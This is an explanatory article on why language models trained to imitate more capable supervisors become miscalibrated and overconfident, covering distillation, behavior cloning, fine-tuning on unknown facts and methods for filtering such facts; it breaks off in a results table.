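# Capability gaps between supervisor and learner as a source of miscalibration

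## What is a capability gap, and what does it mean for a learner to be miscalibrated?

Developers often train one language model (the learner) to reproduce the outputs of another (the supervisor). They may want a small model that is cheaper to run than the large one it copies, or they may build a new model partly from an older model's answers. People learn in much the same way from experts and, increasingly, from chatbots. A capability gap is a difference between supervisor and learner in knowledge, skill, available information or model capacity. A learner is miscalibrated when its confidence does not match how often it is right. A capability gap can cause miscalibration because a manner of speaking is easier to copy than the competence behind it, so the learner may adopt the supervisor's confidence without being right as often.

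In an early case, described in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) took LLaMA, a family of openly available models from Meta, and trained it further on tens of thousands of replies by the far stronger ChatGPT. GPT-4, used as a judge, rated the tone as authoritative in 57% of the original LLaMA's outputs, 98 to 99% of the imitation models' and 98% of ChatGPT's. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitation models' outputs as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on Natural Questions, a test of short factual answers, accuracy fell after the training from 17% to 10% for the model with 7 billion parameters and from 20% to 15% for the one with 13 billion. ChatGPT scored 31%.

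Gudibande and colleagues suspect that part of that drop came from a mismatch in format, since the training data were chatty dialogues and the test calls for answers of a few words. When they trained instead on 6,000 short question-and-answer pairs that ChatGPT had written in the style of the test, accuracy rose to 22% and 27%. The case shows that the imitators matched ChatGPT's tone almost at once while their accuracy stayed well behind, but it does not prove that imitation destroys knowledge. Nobody asked the imitators how likely their answers were to be right, and an authoritative tone doesn't provide a probability, so we cannot say by how much they were overconfident.

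### Stated confidence and token confidence

A model is calibrated if, among the answers it gives with confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ are correct. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that calibration is a property of a whole population of answers and is separate from accuracy. A model that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence doesn't show which answers are wrong. Greater capability doesn't guarantee better calibration either. Among the 15 leading models that ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested in *ConfidenceBench*, the most accurate was not the best calibrated.

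Researchers can measure a model's confidence in two ways. Stated confidence is what the model expresses in words or numbers, such as "I am 90% sure". Token confidence is the probability the model internally assigns to its answer. Tokens are the words and word fragments in which language models read and write. For a long answer, researchers multiply the probabilities of its tokens and usually correct for length. For a multiple-choice question, they can rescale the probabilities of the permitted letters to add up to one and use the probability of the chosen letter, as *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (Hao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) does.

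A model's stated confidence and token confidence often disagree. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, measured both on the same questions for five open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. On MMLU-Pro, a hard test with ten options per question, the models were right 16 to 29% of the time. Their stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above their token confidence. On easier tests, stated confidence was sometimes above token confidence and sometimes below it. There is some evidence of why the two differ. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's internal activity carries well-calibrated information about its accuracy, but along a direction almost unrelated to the one that governs its stated confidence.

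Token confidence is not a definitive measure either, because it depends on the prompt. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held each model's answer fixed and varied only the text before it. Average token confidence was 0.149 when the answer followed a bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it. Confidence after the bare question was below accuracy in 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, while confidence after the original prompt exceeded accuracy in all 20. The same models can therefore appear underconfident or overconfident depending on the prompt, so any claim that a learner has become overconfident has to specify which kind of confidence was measured and how.

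Stated confidence is text, so a learner trained to reproduce a supervisor's sentences also learns to reproduce phrases like "I am 95% sure" and "clearly", and to omit "perhaps" where the supervisor omits it.

### Ten answers, scored five ways

Suppose a learner answers ten questions, states 90% confidence on each, and gets six right.

The overconfidence gap is mean confidence minus accuracy, here 90 − 60 = +30 percentage points. A negative value would mean underconfidence.

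Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the absolute difference between mean confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages these differences, weighted by group size. All ten answers fall into one group, so the ECE is |0.90 − 0.60| = 0.30. Because the differences are absolute, overconfidence in one group cannot cancel underconfidence in another, but one also cannot tell from ECE alone whether a model is overconfident or underconfident.

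The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer has a squared difference of (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and a wrong one has (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, so six right answers and four wrong ones give a score of 0.33.

If the same learner gives the same ten answers but states 60% every time, the gap and the ECE both drop to zero, and the Brier score falls to 0.24. That is the best score any single repeated number can achieve here, because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means a model minimizes its expected score by reporting the true probability. But a user is hardly better off, because the six right answers and the four wrong ones all carry the same number. More generally, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a model can push ECE toward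 zero simply by predicting its overall accuracy for every answer.

The missing property is discrimination, the extent to which confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with half credit for a tie. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduced a stricter version, strict pairwise ranking, which gives no credit for a tie. It is written $P(c_+ > c_-)$, where $c_+$ is the confidence on a right answer and $c_-$ the confidence on a wrong one.

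The last row of the table adds a learner that states 90% on its six right answers and 20% on its four wrong ones.

| Confidence stated | Overconfidence gap | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Strict pairwise ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all ten | +30 points | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 60% on all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 90% on the right, 20% on the wrong | +2 points | 0.14 | 0.022 | 1 | 1 |

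ECE ranks the learner that always reports 60% above the learner whose numbers are useful. The Brier score ranks them correctly because it depends on both calibration and discrimination.

Small models constantly produce ties in confidence. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. The other metrics can miss this, as in an example from Zhang and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, to choose the correct software tool for a request. Accuracy rose from 64.7% to 67.6%, and mean stated confidence rose from 0.971 to 0.996. The overconfidence gap barely changed, from +32.4 to +32.0 points, and the ECE and Brier score improved slightly, but strict pairwise ranking fell from 0.396 to 0.085. The trained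 model's AUROC could not have exceeded about 0.54, which looks like ordinary weak performance. A drawback of strict ranking is that it also penalizes a model that merely rounds its confidence to the nearest ten.

Calibration is also easier to repair than discrimination. Hao and colleagues fitted a two-parameter correction to the token confidence of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and cut its ECE on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 0.183 to 0.090 on held-out questions. The correction did not change the ranking of the answers by confidence. Rescaling may therefore be enough for a learner that has only become too confident, but it cannot restore discrimination in a learner whose confidence no longer varies with its correctness.

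Overconfidence also depends on how hard the test is. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models and found 88% average confidence against 79% accuracy. But the models were underconfident on easy question sets and badly overconfident on hard ones. When asked to guess a person's age at death to within one year, they reported 34.2% confidence, while the true chance was 9.6%. People show the same pattern. Any given test is harder for a weaker learner than for its supervisor, so some of the learner's extra overconfidence would appear even if it had copied nothing, which is a problem for experimental design.

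### How a learner copies a supervisor

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model sees a prompt and an example response, which may come from a person or another model, and training raises the probability of each token in that response. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler et al., 2026) notes that such training shapes when a model answers, how much detail it gives and how confidently it presents its claims. The model learns facts and tone of voice in the same way, by learning to reproduce tokens.

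In distillation from probabilities, the learner (called the student) learns to match the whole distribution that the supervisor (called the teacher) assigns over possible answers. If the teacher gives 60% to one answer and 30% to another, the student learns that split, so it can pick up the teacher's uncertainty as well as its answer. It can also pick up the teacher's miscalibration. In an experiment in *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026), a teacher had a mean token confidence of 74.5% but was right 44.7% of the time, while the student had 48% confidence and 26.6% accuracy. Both were overconfident, the teacher by about 30 points and the student by about 21.

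Distillation from text is SFT on responses that the teacher wrote. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) traces the method to work by Kim and Rush in 2016 and describes it as the dominant baseline. Gudibande and colleagues also used it with ChatGPT, whose probabilities they could not see. Text carries less information about the teacher's uncertainty than probabilities do. A teacher that is 60% sure of an answer will often state it without a hedge, and the student then gets no information about the remaining 40% unless the developers collect many samples for the same question.

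To see how the choice of method could bear on confidence, one needs a way to measure the distance between two distributions. The standard one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_{v} P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

The sum runs over every possible next token $v$. The measure is not symmetric. Forward KL uses the teacher as $P$ and the student as $Q$, so it heavily penalizes the student for giving low probability to tokens that the teacher rates as likely. Reverse KL swaps them, so it penalizes the student for generating tokens that the teacher rates as unlikely. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) explains that forward KL pushes a student to cover all of the teacher's options, while reverse KL lets it concentrate on one and ignore the rest.

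Suppose a text could continue with either "so" or "wait". If the teacher gives each word 50% and the student gives "so" 99%, the student's penalty is 1.61 under forward KL but only 0.64 under reverse KL. If the teacher gives "so" 99% and the student gives each word 50%, the two penalties swap. Reverse KL therefore penalizes a student less than forward KL does for being confident where its teacher is uncertain, and more for being uncertain where its teacher is confident. The derivation in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) shows that reverse KL is infinite if the student gives any probability to a token to which the teacher gives none.

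On-policy distillation usually minimizes reverse KL. The student writes the response and the teacher scores it token by token, because a student trained only on its teacher's text never practices recovering from its own mistakes. In the most common version, described in *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), training reinforces a token if the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student did and suppresses it otherwise. In self-distillation, the teacher is the same model as the student but has privileged context, such as a worked solution that the student does not see. Zhang and colleagues used this arrangement in their tool-choice experiment.

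### Four gaps that predict different failures

Model size and benchmark scores can be poor measures of a capability gap. Yang and colleagues tested a student with 1.5 billion parameters that averaged 25.5% on six sets of competition mathematics. On-policy distillation from a 7-billion-parameter teacher with the same training recipe left it at 24.9 to 25.5%. A teacher no larger than the student, but with additional reinforcement learning, raised it to 29.9 to 31.6%, even when both teachers had failed all the training problems. These results concern accuracy, not confidence, but they suggest that a gap is better described by what the supervisor has that the learner lacks. Most real pairs differ in several ways at once, as ChatGPT and LLaMA surely did. Self-distillation with privileged context is the clearest exception.

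In a **knowledge gap**, the supervisor has facts that the learner lacks. Becker and colleagues count a training response as beyond the learner's knowledge if it contains a claim that the learner cannot consistently recall when asked about it in several ways. They tested a 4-billion-parameter model on a popular set of responses written by volunteers, and it could recall 79.4% of the factual claims, leaving about a fifth beyond its knowledge. A learner trained across a knowledge gap is likely to invent facts confidently, mostly about obscure subjects, while remaining reasonably calibrated on familiar ones.

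In a **skill gap**, supervisor and learner have the same information, but the learner draws worse inferences from it. Suppose the supervisor gets each step of a derivation right 99% of the time and the learner 95%. They then succeed 98% and 90% of the time over two steps, and 82% and 36% over twenty. A learner that has copied the supervisor's confidence is overconfident by 8 percentage points on the two-step problem and 46 on the twenty-step one, so a skill gap should produce overconfidence that grows with the length and difficulty of the task. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) similarly predicts that a reliability estimate fitted to the teacher will be too optimistic wherever the teacher would succeed and the student would not, but adds that this remains largely untested for agents. A skill gap can also hurt accuracy. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a "small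 model learnability gap", in which a strong teacher's reasoning is too long or too complex for a small student to absorb.

In an information gap, the supervisor sees something that the learner will not have when it works alone, such as the answer key. The two may otherwise be equal. The answer key makes the supervisor sure of easy and hard questions alike, so the learner has no pattern of doubt to copy. It will probably become highly confident on every question and lose discrimination between right and wrong answers. More training of the same kind should not help. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the extra context adds any information about whether an answer will be correct, no function of the question alone can reproduce the supervisor's chance of success.

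A **capacity gap** exists when the learner is too small, or has the wrong structure, to represent the function that the supervisor computes. Huang (2026), in *Foundations of Reliable Inference*, treats this as a limit on compact models, which cannot make reliable decisions on every input even after distillation, and proposes passing the remaining inputs to the large model. A capacity gap should therefore persist however much data is added, with errors concentrated where the supervisor's function is most intricate. It is the only gap for which the direction of miscalibration is hard to predict. A learner that cannot fit all of its supervisor's options may spread probability too widely under forward KL and look underconfident, or concentrate it on a single option under reverse KL and look far too confident.

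## Why would copying a more capable supervisor make a learner overconfident?

A capable supervisor rarely says "I don't know", because it usually does know. A learner that copies its answers will say it just as rarely, even if the learner knows much less. Leo Gao (2021) gave the simplest form of this argument in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*. Behavior cloning means training a system to imitate an expert's recorded actions, and SFT is the version for text. Gao argues that the system becomes overconfident if the expert knows more than it does, and underconfident if the expert knows less.

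### Averaging over what the supervisor knew

Let $x$ be the supervisor's response and $h$ a fact that the supervisor knew and the learner does not. The learner has to predict $x$ without $h$, so the best it can do is to average over the possibilities:

$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h)$$

Here $P(h)$ is the probability the learner assigns to each version $h$ of the missing fact, and $P(x \mid h)$ is the probability that the supervisor would write $x$ if that version were true. Drawing a response from this average is equivalent to guessing an $h$ at random according to $P(h)$ and then responding as the supervisor would after observing it.

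Suppose someone asks when a certain bridge opened. The supervisor knows the year and would state it. The learner gives 50% to 1931, 30% to 1932 and 20% to 1933, so it will answer with each year in those proportions. It will never answer "I'm not sure", because the supervisor would not have written that, whichever year was correct. The learner's probabilities still reflect its uncertainty, but a user who reads a single answer can't see it.

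Successful training produces this overconfidence, because a learner that gave some probability to "I'm not sure" would predict the supervisor's text less well. A larger model or more examples of the same kind therefore won't help, except to the extent that the learner picks up the facts it was missing. Gao expects even superhuman models to be overconfident if developers train them this way.

The argument also applies to gaps in skill. Gao imagines an environment where using a calculator slightly reduces the reward. A person who is good at mental arithmetic will seldom use it. A learner that is bad at mental arithmetic will copy that habit and use the calculator too seldom. It sees the same sums as the person, but the result of a sum that it can't work out reliably plays the same role as a hidden fact.

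When the learner instead knows more than its supervisor, it asks for information it doesn't need and ignores what it knows in order to match the supervisor's decisions. Gao considers this less dangerous, although it wastes resources and could lead developers to underestimate the model. A single learner can have both problems in different domains.

Gao worries most that this failure gives no warning. Developers could in theory put everything the supervisor knew into the prompt, but people leave a great deal unsaid, and the learner guesses at whatever the developers forget to include. The slides of Stanford's *Imitation Learning* lecture give the example of a scraped conversation in which one message asks how last weekend's basketball game was. The writer knew there had been a game, but a model trained on such messages lacks that information and may ask a stranger the same question.

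### A hundred questions

Suppose a supervisor knows the answers to 95 of 100 questions and hedges on the other 5. The learner knows 60 and cannot tell which questions the supervisor would hedge on. It has learned only that hedges are rare, so it hedges on about 5 questions chosen at random. Three of those hedges will fall on questions it could have answered. It answers the remaining 95 in the supervisor's confident manner and gets 38 of them wrong, or 40%, assuming that a guess never hits. (If the questions had four options each, lucky guesses would bring that down to 30%.)

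Now let the supervisor know 40 answers and the learner 80. The learner hedges on 60 questions, although 20 hedges would have been enough.

| | Supervisor knows 95, learner knows 60 | Supervisor knows 40, learner knows 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges the learner gives | 5 | 60 |
| Hedges it ought to give | 40 | 20 |
| Hedges on questions it knows | 3 | 48 |
| Confident answers, right | 57 | 32 |
| Confident answers, wrong | 38 | 8 |

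Even in the second case, a fifth of the learner's confident answers are wrong, while all of the supervisor's were correct. So a learner can hedge far too much overall and still be overconfident in the answers it doesn't hedge.

The harm shrinks if the learner can recognize hard questions, but in the first case only slightly. Suppose the learner knows exactly which 40 answers it lacks, and the supervisor's 5 hard questions are among them. The supervisor hedged on those 5 and answered the other 35 confidently, so imitation gives the learner almost no reason to hedge when it knows it lacks the answer. A perfect imitator will hedge on only one in eight of the 40 questions. All its hedges are now in the right places, but 35 of its 95 confident answers (37%) are still wrong.

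Overlap between the questions that the supervisor and the learner find hard matters much more when the supervisor hedges often. If the supervisor knew 70 answers and hedged on 30, the same learner, which knows 60, would get 40% of its confident answers wrong if its hedges fell at random, but only 14% (10 out of 70) if it hedged only where it lacked the answer. Let $k_S$ and $k_L$ be the shares of questions that the supervisor and the learner know. With random hedges, the error rate among confident answers is $1 - k_L$, regardless of how much the supervisor knows. With full overlap and a more capable supervisor, it is $(k_S - k_L)/k_S$, which goes to zero as the gap closes. In the reverse case, where the learner knows more than the supervisor, full overlap removes the 8 confident errors but leaves 40 needless hedges.

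### When a guess turns into evidence

The learner's overconfidence is worse in a longer text or a series of actions than in a single answer, because the learner predicts what comes next from a record that includes its own earlier guesses.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, show this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who has been told where the prize is always opens the right box. The learner sees which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert was told. When the learner acts on its own, it opens each box with probability ½, which is reasonable. But in all its data, the opened box held the prize. Once the learner has chosen a box, it treats the choice as if an informed expert had made it and predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is still ½.

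In principle, the learner can correct this by treating its choice as an intervention, which it set rather than observed. Let $\theta$ be the location of the prize and $a$ the choice. In the notation of causal inference, $P(\theta \mid a)$ is 1 for the chosen box, while $P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a))$ stays at ½.

This refines Gao's argument in one respect. Guessing a hidden fact and acting on the guess is a sound strategy, called Thompson sampling. Ortega and colleagues note that it converges to the expert's behavior under broad conditions, provided that the learner does not count its own actions as evidence. In their example, a gambling machine has five arms, one of which pays 75% of the time and the others 25%. The demonstrator picks the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose the imitator tries arm 3 at random. If it treats that choice as the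 demonstrator's, its belief that arm 3 is best jumps from 20% to 60% before it has seen any payout. Over twenty rounds, two of the three imitators that made this mistake settled on a wrong arm. All three that treated their choices as interventions rather than evidence ended up playing mostly the best arm. Six runs are too few to show how often this happens, but the mechanism follows from Bayes' rule.

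*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski et al., 2024) describes how the same thing could happen in a language model. A model that is asked who wrote a research paper, and doesn't know, might guess "Maxwell". The text now contains the claim that Maxwell is the author, and people who wrote such claims in the training data generally had grounds for them, so the model continues as if the claim were known to be true.

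They also describe the opposite case, where copying weak players makes a model too cautious. In a game of three rounds, a player picks a diamond or a heart each time. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time whatever follows, and everything else loses. Among players who choose at random, two thirds of the winners started with a heart, because few who started with a diamond went on to pick two more. A model that imitates those winners will also start with a heart two thirds of the time. When it starts with a diamond, it always picks the other two, so it could win every game by starting that way, but it wins only two thirds of them.

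More data of the same kind fixes neither problem. Douglas and colleagues prove, for a simplified setting, that retraining a model on its own actions can fix them if the new data show what happened after the model acted. Without that feedback, retraining may make things worse. Ortega and colleagues warn that adding a model's own text to its training corpus would only confirm its delusions. They also point out that the harm should be small when the prompt or the surroundings reveal most of what the expert knew, because the model then has little left to guess.

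### The right action may be missing from the demonstrations

A learner with less information than its supervisor often needs to do something the supervisor never had to do, such as ask, check or take a safe option. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with four doors. The first opens with a code and always gives a reward of 1. Of the three unlocked doors, one gives 2 and the other two give −2, and the rewards are shuffled among them every time. An expert who knows the good door opens it at once and gets 2. The imitator learns to open one of the three at random, for an average reward of −⅔. It would have done better to learn the code, but the expert never demonstrated using the first door.

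Weihs and colleagues prove that perfect imitation has this result. If the learner can represent any policy (a rule for choosing actions) that depends only on what it sees, it averages the teacher's behavior over all situations that look the same to it, which is Gao's sum applied to actions. In their experiments, learners did better when the teacher's view was closer to their own. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) likewise attributes the failure to the expert never demonstrating exploratory behavior.

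How much a learner loses depends on how the demonstrator used the information the learner lacks. In a driving example from *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022), the demonstrator combines front, rear and side views and earns the full reward of 1. Without the side camera, no policy earns more than 0.5, because the right action depends on all three views together, and the front and rear views are useless without the side view. In other cases, the learner doesn't need the missing information. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives a complete test for whether imitation is possible, given a diagram of what causes what.

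Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, describes an odder case in Arbital's *Against mimicry*. A person stacks blocks in three seconds and succeeds 95% of the time. A robot can also stack them, but needs ten seconds. It can also knock the blocks over just as the person sometimes does. By many natural measures of similarity, the robot's best imitation is to knock the blocks over every time, because the person never takes ten seconds to stack them. The robot's failure is visible, but a wrong answer in an expert's tone looks the same as a right one.

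### Labelers who know more than the model

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied the argument to chatbots in a 2023 talk. According to The Decoder, he compared a model's knowledge to a graph of facts from pretraining, and fine-tuning to learning a function that reads answers off the graph. If the graph contains the genre of *Star Wars*, training on the answer "Sci-Fi" teaches the model to report what it knows. But if the title of the Han Solo spin-off film is missing, training on the answer "Solo" teaches the model to produce a title whether or not it knows one. The labelers who write the training answers can't see the graph, so they can't avoid questions whose answers are missing from it.

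In a written version of the argument, the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg (2023) describes two things that may happen when a model is trained on an answer it doesn't know. It may memorize that one answer, which does little harm or good. Or it may generalize, which is what developers want from fine-tuning, but in this case it learns to make things up. Goldberg limits the claim to questions that draw on the model's own knowledge. When the model only has to summarize or translate a text in the prompt, it has the same information as the supervisor, and imitation works well.

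Schulman expected small models trained on ChatGPT's output to invent facts more often, because ChatGPT, like a labeler who knows more than the model, gives answers the model doesn't know. Goldberg adds that such a model may also make the opposite error, learning to abstain on questions that it can answer but ChatGPT could not. Labelers who know less than the model would teach it to withhold answers in the same way. Neither account includes an experiment, and Gao's only evidence is that GPT-2 and GPT-3 hallucinate, which they might do for other reasons. Fine-tuning experiments could test whether training a model on facts it doesn't know teaches it to guess.

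### Calibrated about the supervisor or about the truth

This argument applies to the learner's stated confidence, but not necessarily to its token confidence. In the bridge example, the learner put 50% on 1931. If it imitates the supervisor well, the supervisor would have given half of the answers to which the learner assigns 50%. If the supervisor is also always right, half of those answers are correct, so the learner's token confidence is well calibrated. Its stated confidence is not, because it writes "I'm certain" when it predicts that the supervisor would have written that, even if its own answer has only a 50% chance of being right.

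In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue that pretraining and SFT should produce calibrated models. Both use cross-entropy loss, which penalizes a model for giving low probability to the actual text. If a model put 70% on answers that were right 60% of the time, it could lower its loss just by shifting some probability away from them, and training should lead to such an easy improvement. To test this, they drew 50 answers per question, grouped them by meaning and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Nearly all the pretrained models they tested, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered directly. In one family based on Mistral-7B, the version with SFT alone was better calibrated than the version that also had direct preference optimization (training on pairs of a preferred and a rejected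 answer).

Under the same theory, this protection requires a model that can estimate, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. Calibration did break down when models reasoned step by step through mathematics problems. The theory also concerns calibration to the training data, which is only as accurate as its sources, so Nakkiran and colleagues would not be surprised by poor calibration on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. If a supervisor is wrong on a fifth of the questions, a learner perfectly calibrated to the supervisor's answers can still be up to 20 percentage points too confident on average.

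*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) shows a learner reproducing the errors in its training targets. Students based on the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen3-14B learned to state confidence scores, and differed only in where those scores came from. One student's scores were the share of sampled answers that agreed with each other, and another's came from a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. On 13.4% of the questions, the agreement scores were far below the probe's and understated accuracy by 0.38. The student trained on the agreement scores reproduced this error, while the student trained on the probe's scores stated confidence close to the probe's.

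Token confidence may not stay calibrated after fine-tuning. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares six models before and after instruction tuning (training to follow requests) and finds that accuracy rose by 3.7% on average while expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 13.1%. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) finds overconfidence after instruction tuning whatever the dataset. Many published instruction-tuned models have also had reward-based training, so these comparisons do not show how much of the damage came from imitation. But imitation could cause some of it even if the supervisor knew no more than the learner. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the good calibration of pretrained models partly to developers stopping training before the loss on unseen text begins to rise. A developer who runs many passes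 over a small set of expert answers may well go past that point.

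## Does training on facts the learner does not know teach it to guess?

Testing this requires first finding out which facts a model already knows. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, did so for PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, after pretraining and before any fine-tuning. They took questions about single facts, such as where a town is or who founded a company, and wrote ten prompts for each question, each containing four solved examples of the same kind. For each prompt, they collected one greedy answer (the model takes the most probable token at every step) and 16 randomly sampled ones. They used the resulting 170 answers per question to sort the questions into four categories.

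| Category | Criterion | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Every greedy answer is right | 24% |
| Maybe known | Some greedy answers are right | 23% |
| Weakly known | No greedy answer is right, but some random ones are | 17% |
| Unknown | All 170 answers are wrong | 36% |

The "unknown" label seems accurate, because fine-tuning on other facts never raised accuracy on unknown test questions above 3.2%.

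Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, for up to 50 passes over the data, and tested it on questions about other facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on new questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes, when it could reproduce most of the known training answers but few of the unknown ones. At that point the unknown examples had done almost no harm, and deleting them from the dataset made hardly any difference. With further training the model memorized them too, and its accuracy fell. A straight line describes the relationship well ($R^2 = 0.86$):

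$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to reproduce, and $u$ is the corresponding share for unknown facts. If half of the training set is unknown, memorizing that half should lower accuracy by about 4 percentage points, and accuracy did fall from 43.0% to 38.8%. Since the model answered every question, each percentage point of lost accuracy is one more wrong answer per hundred questions.

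The harm also spread to seven kinds of question that the training data did not contain. Training on the locations of unfamiliar towns, for example, made the model worse at naming the founders of companies. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned to give ungrounded answers in general, as Schulman had predicted. But a habit of guessing when it doesn't know the answer doesn't easily explain why the model also began to miss questions it used to get right every time. After 50 passes over a dataset made up entirely of unknown facts, its accuracy on these highly known test questions was 55.8%, down from 95.6% at the early peak.

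They also tried replacing the answers to the unknown training questions with "I don't know". When half the training questions were unknown, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Per hundred questions, it gave about 7 fewer right answers and about 35 fewer wrong ones. Further training no longer reduced the accuracy of the answers it gave. All of these results come from one model and questions with answers of a few words.

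### Keeping unknown facts out of longer responses

A typical training response contains many claims, and the model may know only some of them. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) began with a case where the supervisor differed from the learner only in the information it had. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 wrote one set of biographies from memory and another using retrieved documents. According to FActScore, which splits a text into single claims and checks each against a reference source, 39.1% of the claims were right in the first set and 55.4% in the second. Lin, Gao and colleagues then fine-tuned a copy of the same model on each set. The copy trained on the biographies written from memory scored 37.9%, and the copy trained on the more accurate ones scored 35.7%.

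A difference of two points on 183 people is small. The difference was much larger when Lin and colleagues used direct preference optimization, with the document-aided biographies as the preferred answers and the ones from memory as the rejected answers. That model scored only 23.5%. They built their method, FLAME, on these findings. It replaces the human-written response with the base model's own whenever a prompt asks for facts.

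In *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (2025), Wu, Ni and colleagues kept the human responses but edited them. Their method, UNIT-cut, split each response into claims, used token probabilities to estimate how uncertain the model was about each, and removed the most uncertain quarter. Without this filter, training on a full set of specialist answers rather than a tenth of it lowered the share of true claims in biographies from 56.5% to 50.2%. With the filter, more data improved truthfulness, although a GPT-4o judge rated the responses less helpful. The loss of truthfulness without the filter appeared after only three passes through the data, earlier than the results of Gekhman and colleagues would suggest, though the model was different and the answers were much longer.

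Each method uses a rough test of what the model knows. FLAME treats everything the model writes as known, including its mistakes. UNIT-cut relies on token probabilities, which depend on wording and separate true claims from false ones poorly. The best cutoff Wu and colleagues could find on test responses classified only about 62% of claims correctly, averaged over true and false ones (chance is 50%).

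Becker and colleagues compared both methods with two of their own. Evidence Rewrite starts from the base model's response, as FLAME does, but checks each claim against Wikipedia and keeps only the supported ones. Recall Rewrite starts from the human response and tests the base model on every claim in it.

### How Recall Rewrite works

The base model, Qwen3-4B, was trained on 3,468 prompts with responses written by volunteers. A second model, GPT-5 mini, did everything except answer the test questions.

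1. GPT-5 mini splits a response into claims. It sets aside those that need no stored knowledge, such as opinions or inferences from the prompt, and these always stay in.
2. For each remaining claim, it writes five different questions that make sense without the original conversation.
3. The base model answers each question twice.
4. GPT-5 mini judges whether each of the ten answers supports the claim, contradicts it or is unrelated. The claim counts as known if at least two questions received a supporting answer and no more than two received a contradicting one.
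5. GPT-5 mini rewrites the response without the unknown claims, keeping its style and structure. If too little is left to answer the prompt, it writes a refusal instead.

Requiring two supporting questions guards against one that gives away its own answer, and tolerating two contradictions allows for questions with more than one right answer.

One response included the true claim that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. All ten times, the base model gave 27%, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy, so Recall Rewrite deleted the claim. Another response correctly identified some lyrics as the Beatles' "Dear Prudence". The base model attributed them to U2 all ten times, and the whole response became a refusal.

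The procedure removed 8,199 claims and turned 302 responses into refusals. It also made mistakes. It deleted the claim that Warsaw became the capital of Poland-Lithuania in 1596 because the questions asked for both the city and the year. The base model gave the right year nine times out of ten, but answers to three of the five questions named the wrong city. Seven of the refusals replaced responses in which no claim had failed the test. One of those responses contained the correct inference that someone who has eaten no food today has eaten no pizza.

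### Fewer false claims, partly because of refusals

Becker and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on each version of the data and asked each model for biographies of 500 people. The counts of unsupported claims below are approximate and are calculated from the other columns.

| Training data | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Share supported | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original responses | 4 | 5,061 | 9,000 | 36.0% | 34.1 |
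| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 9,800 | 34.0% | 33.4 |
| UNIT-cut | 3 | 5,043 | 6,100 | 45.1% | 43.1 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 5,000 | 42.3% | 39.9 |
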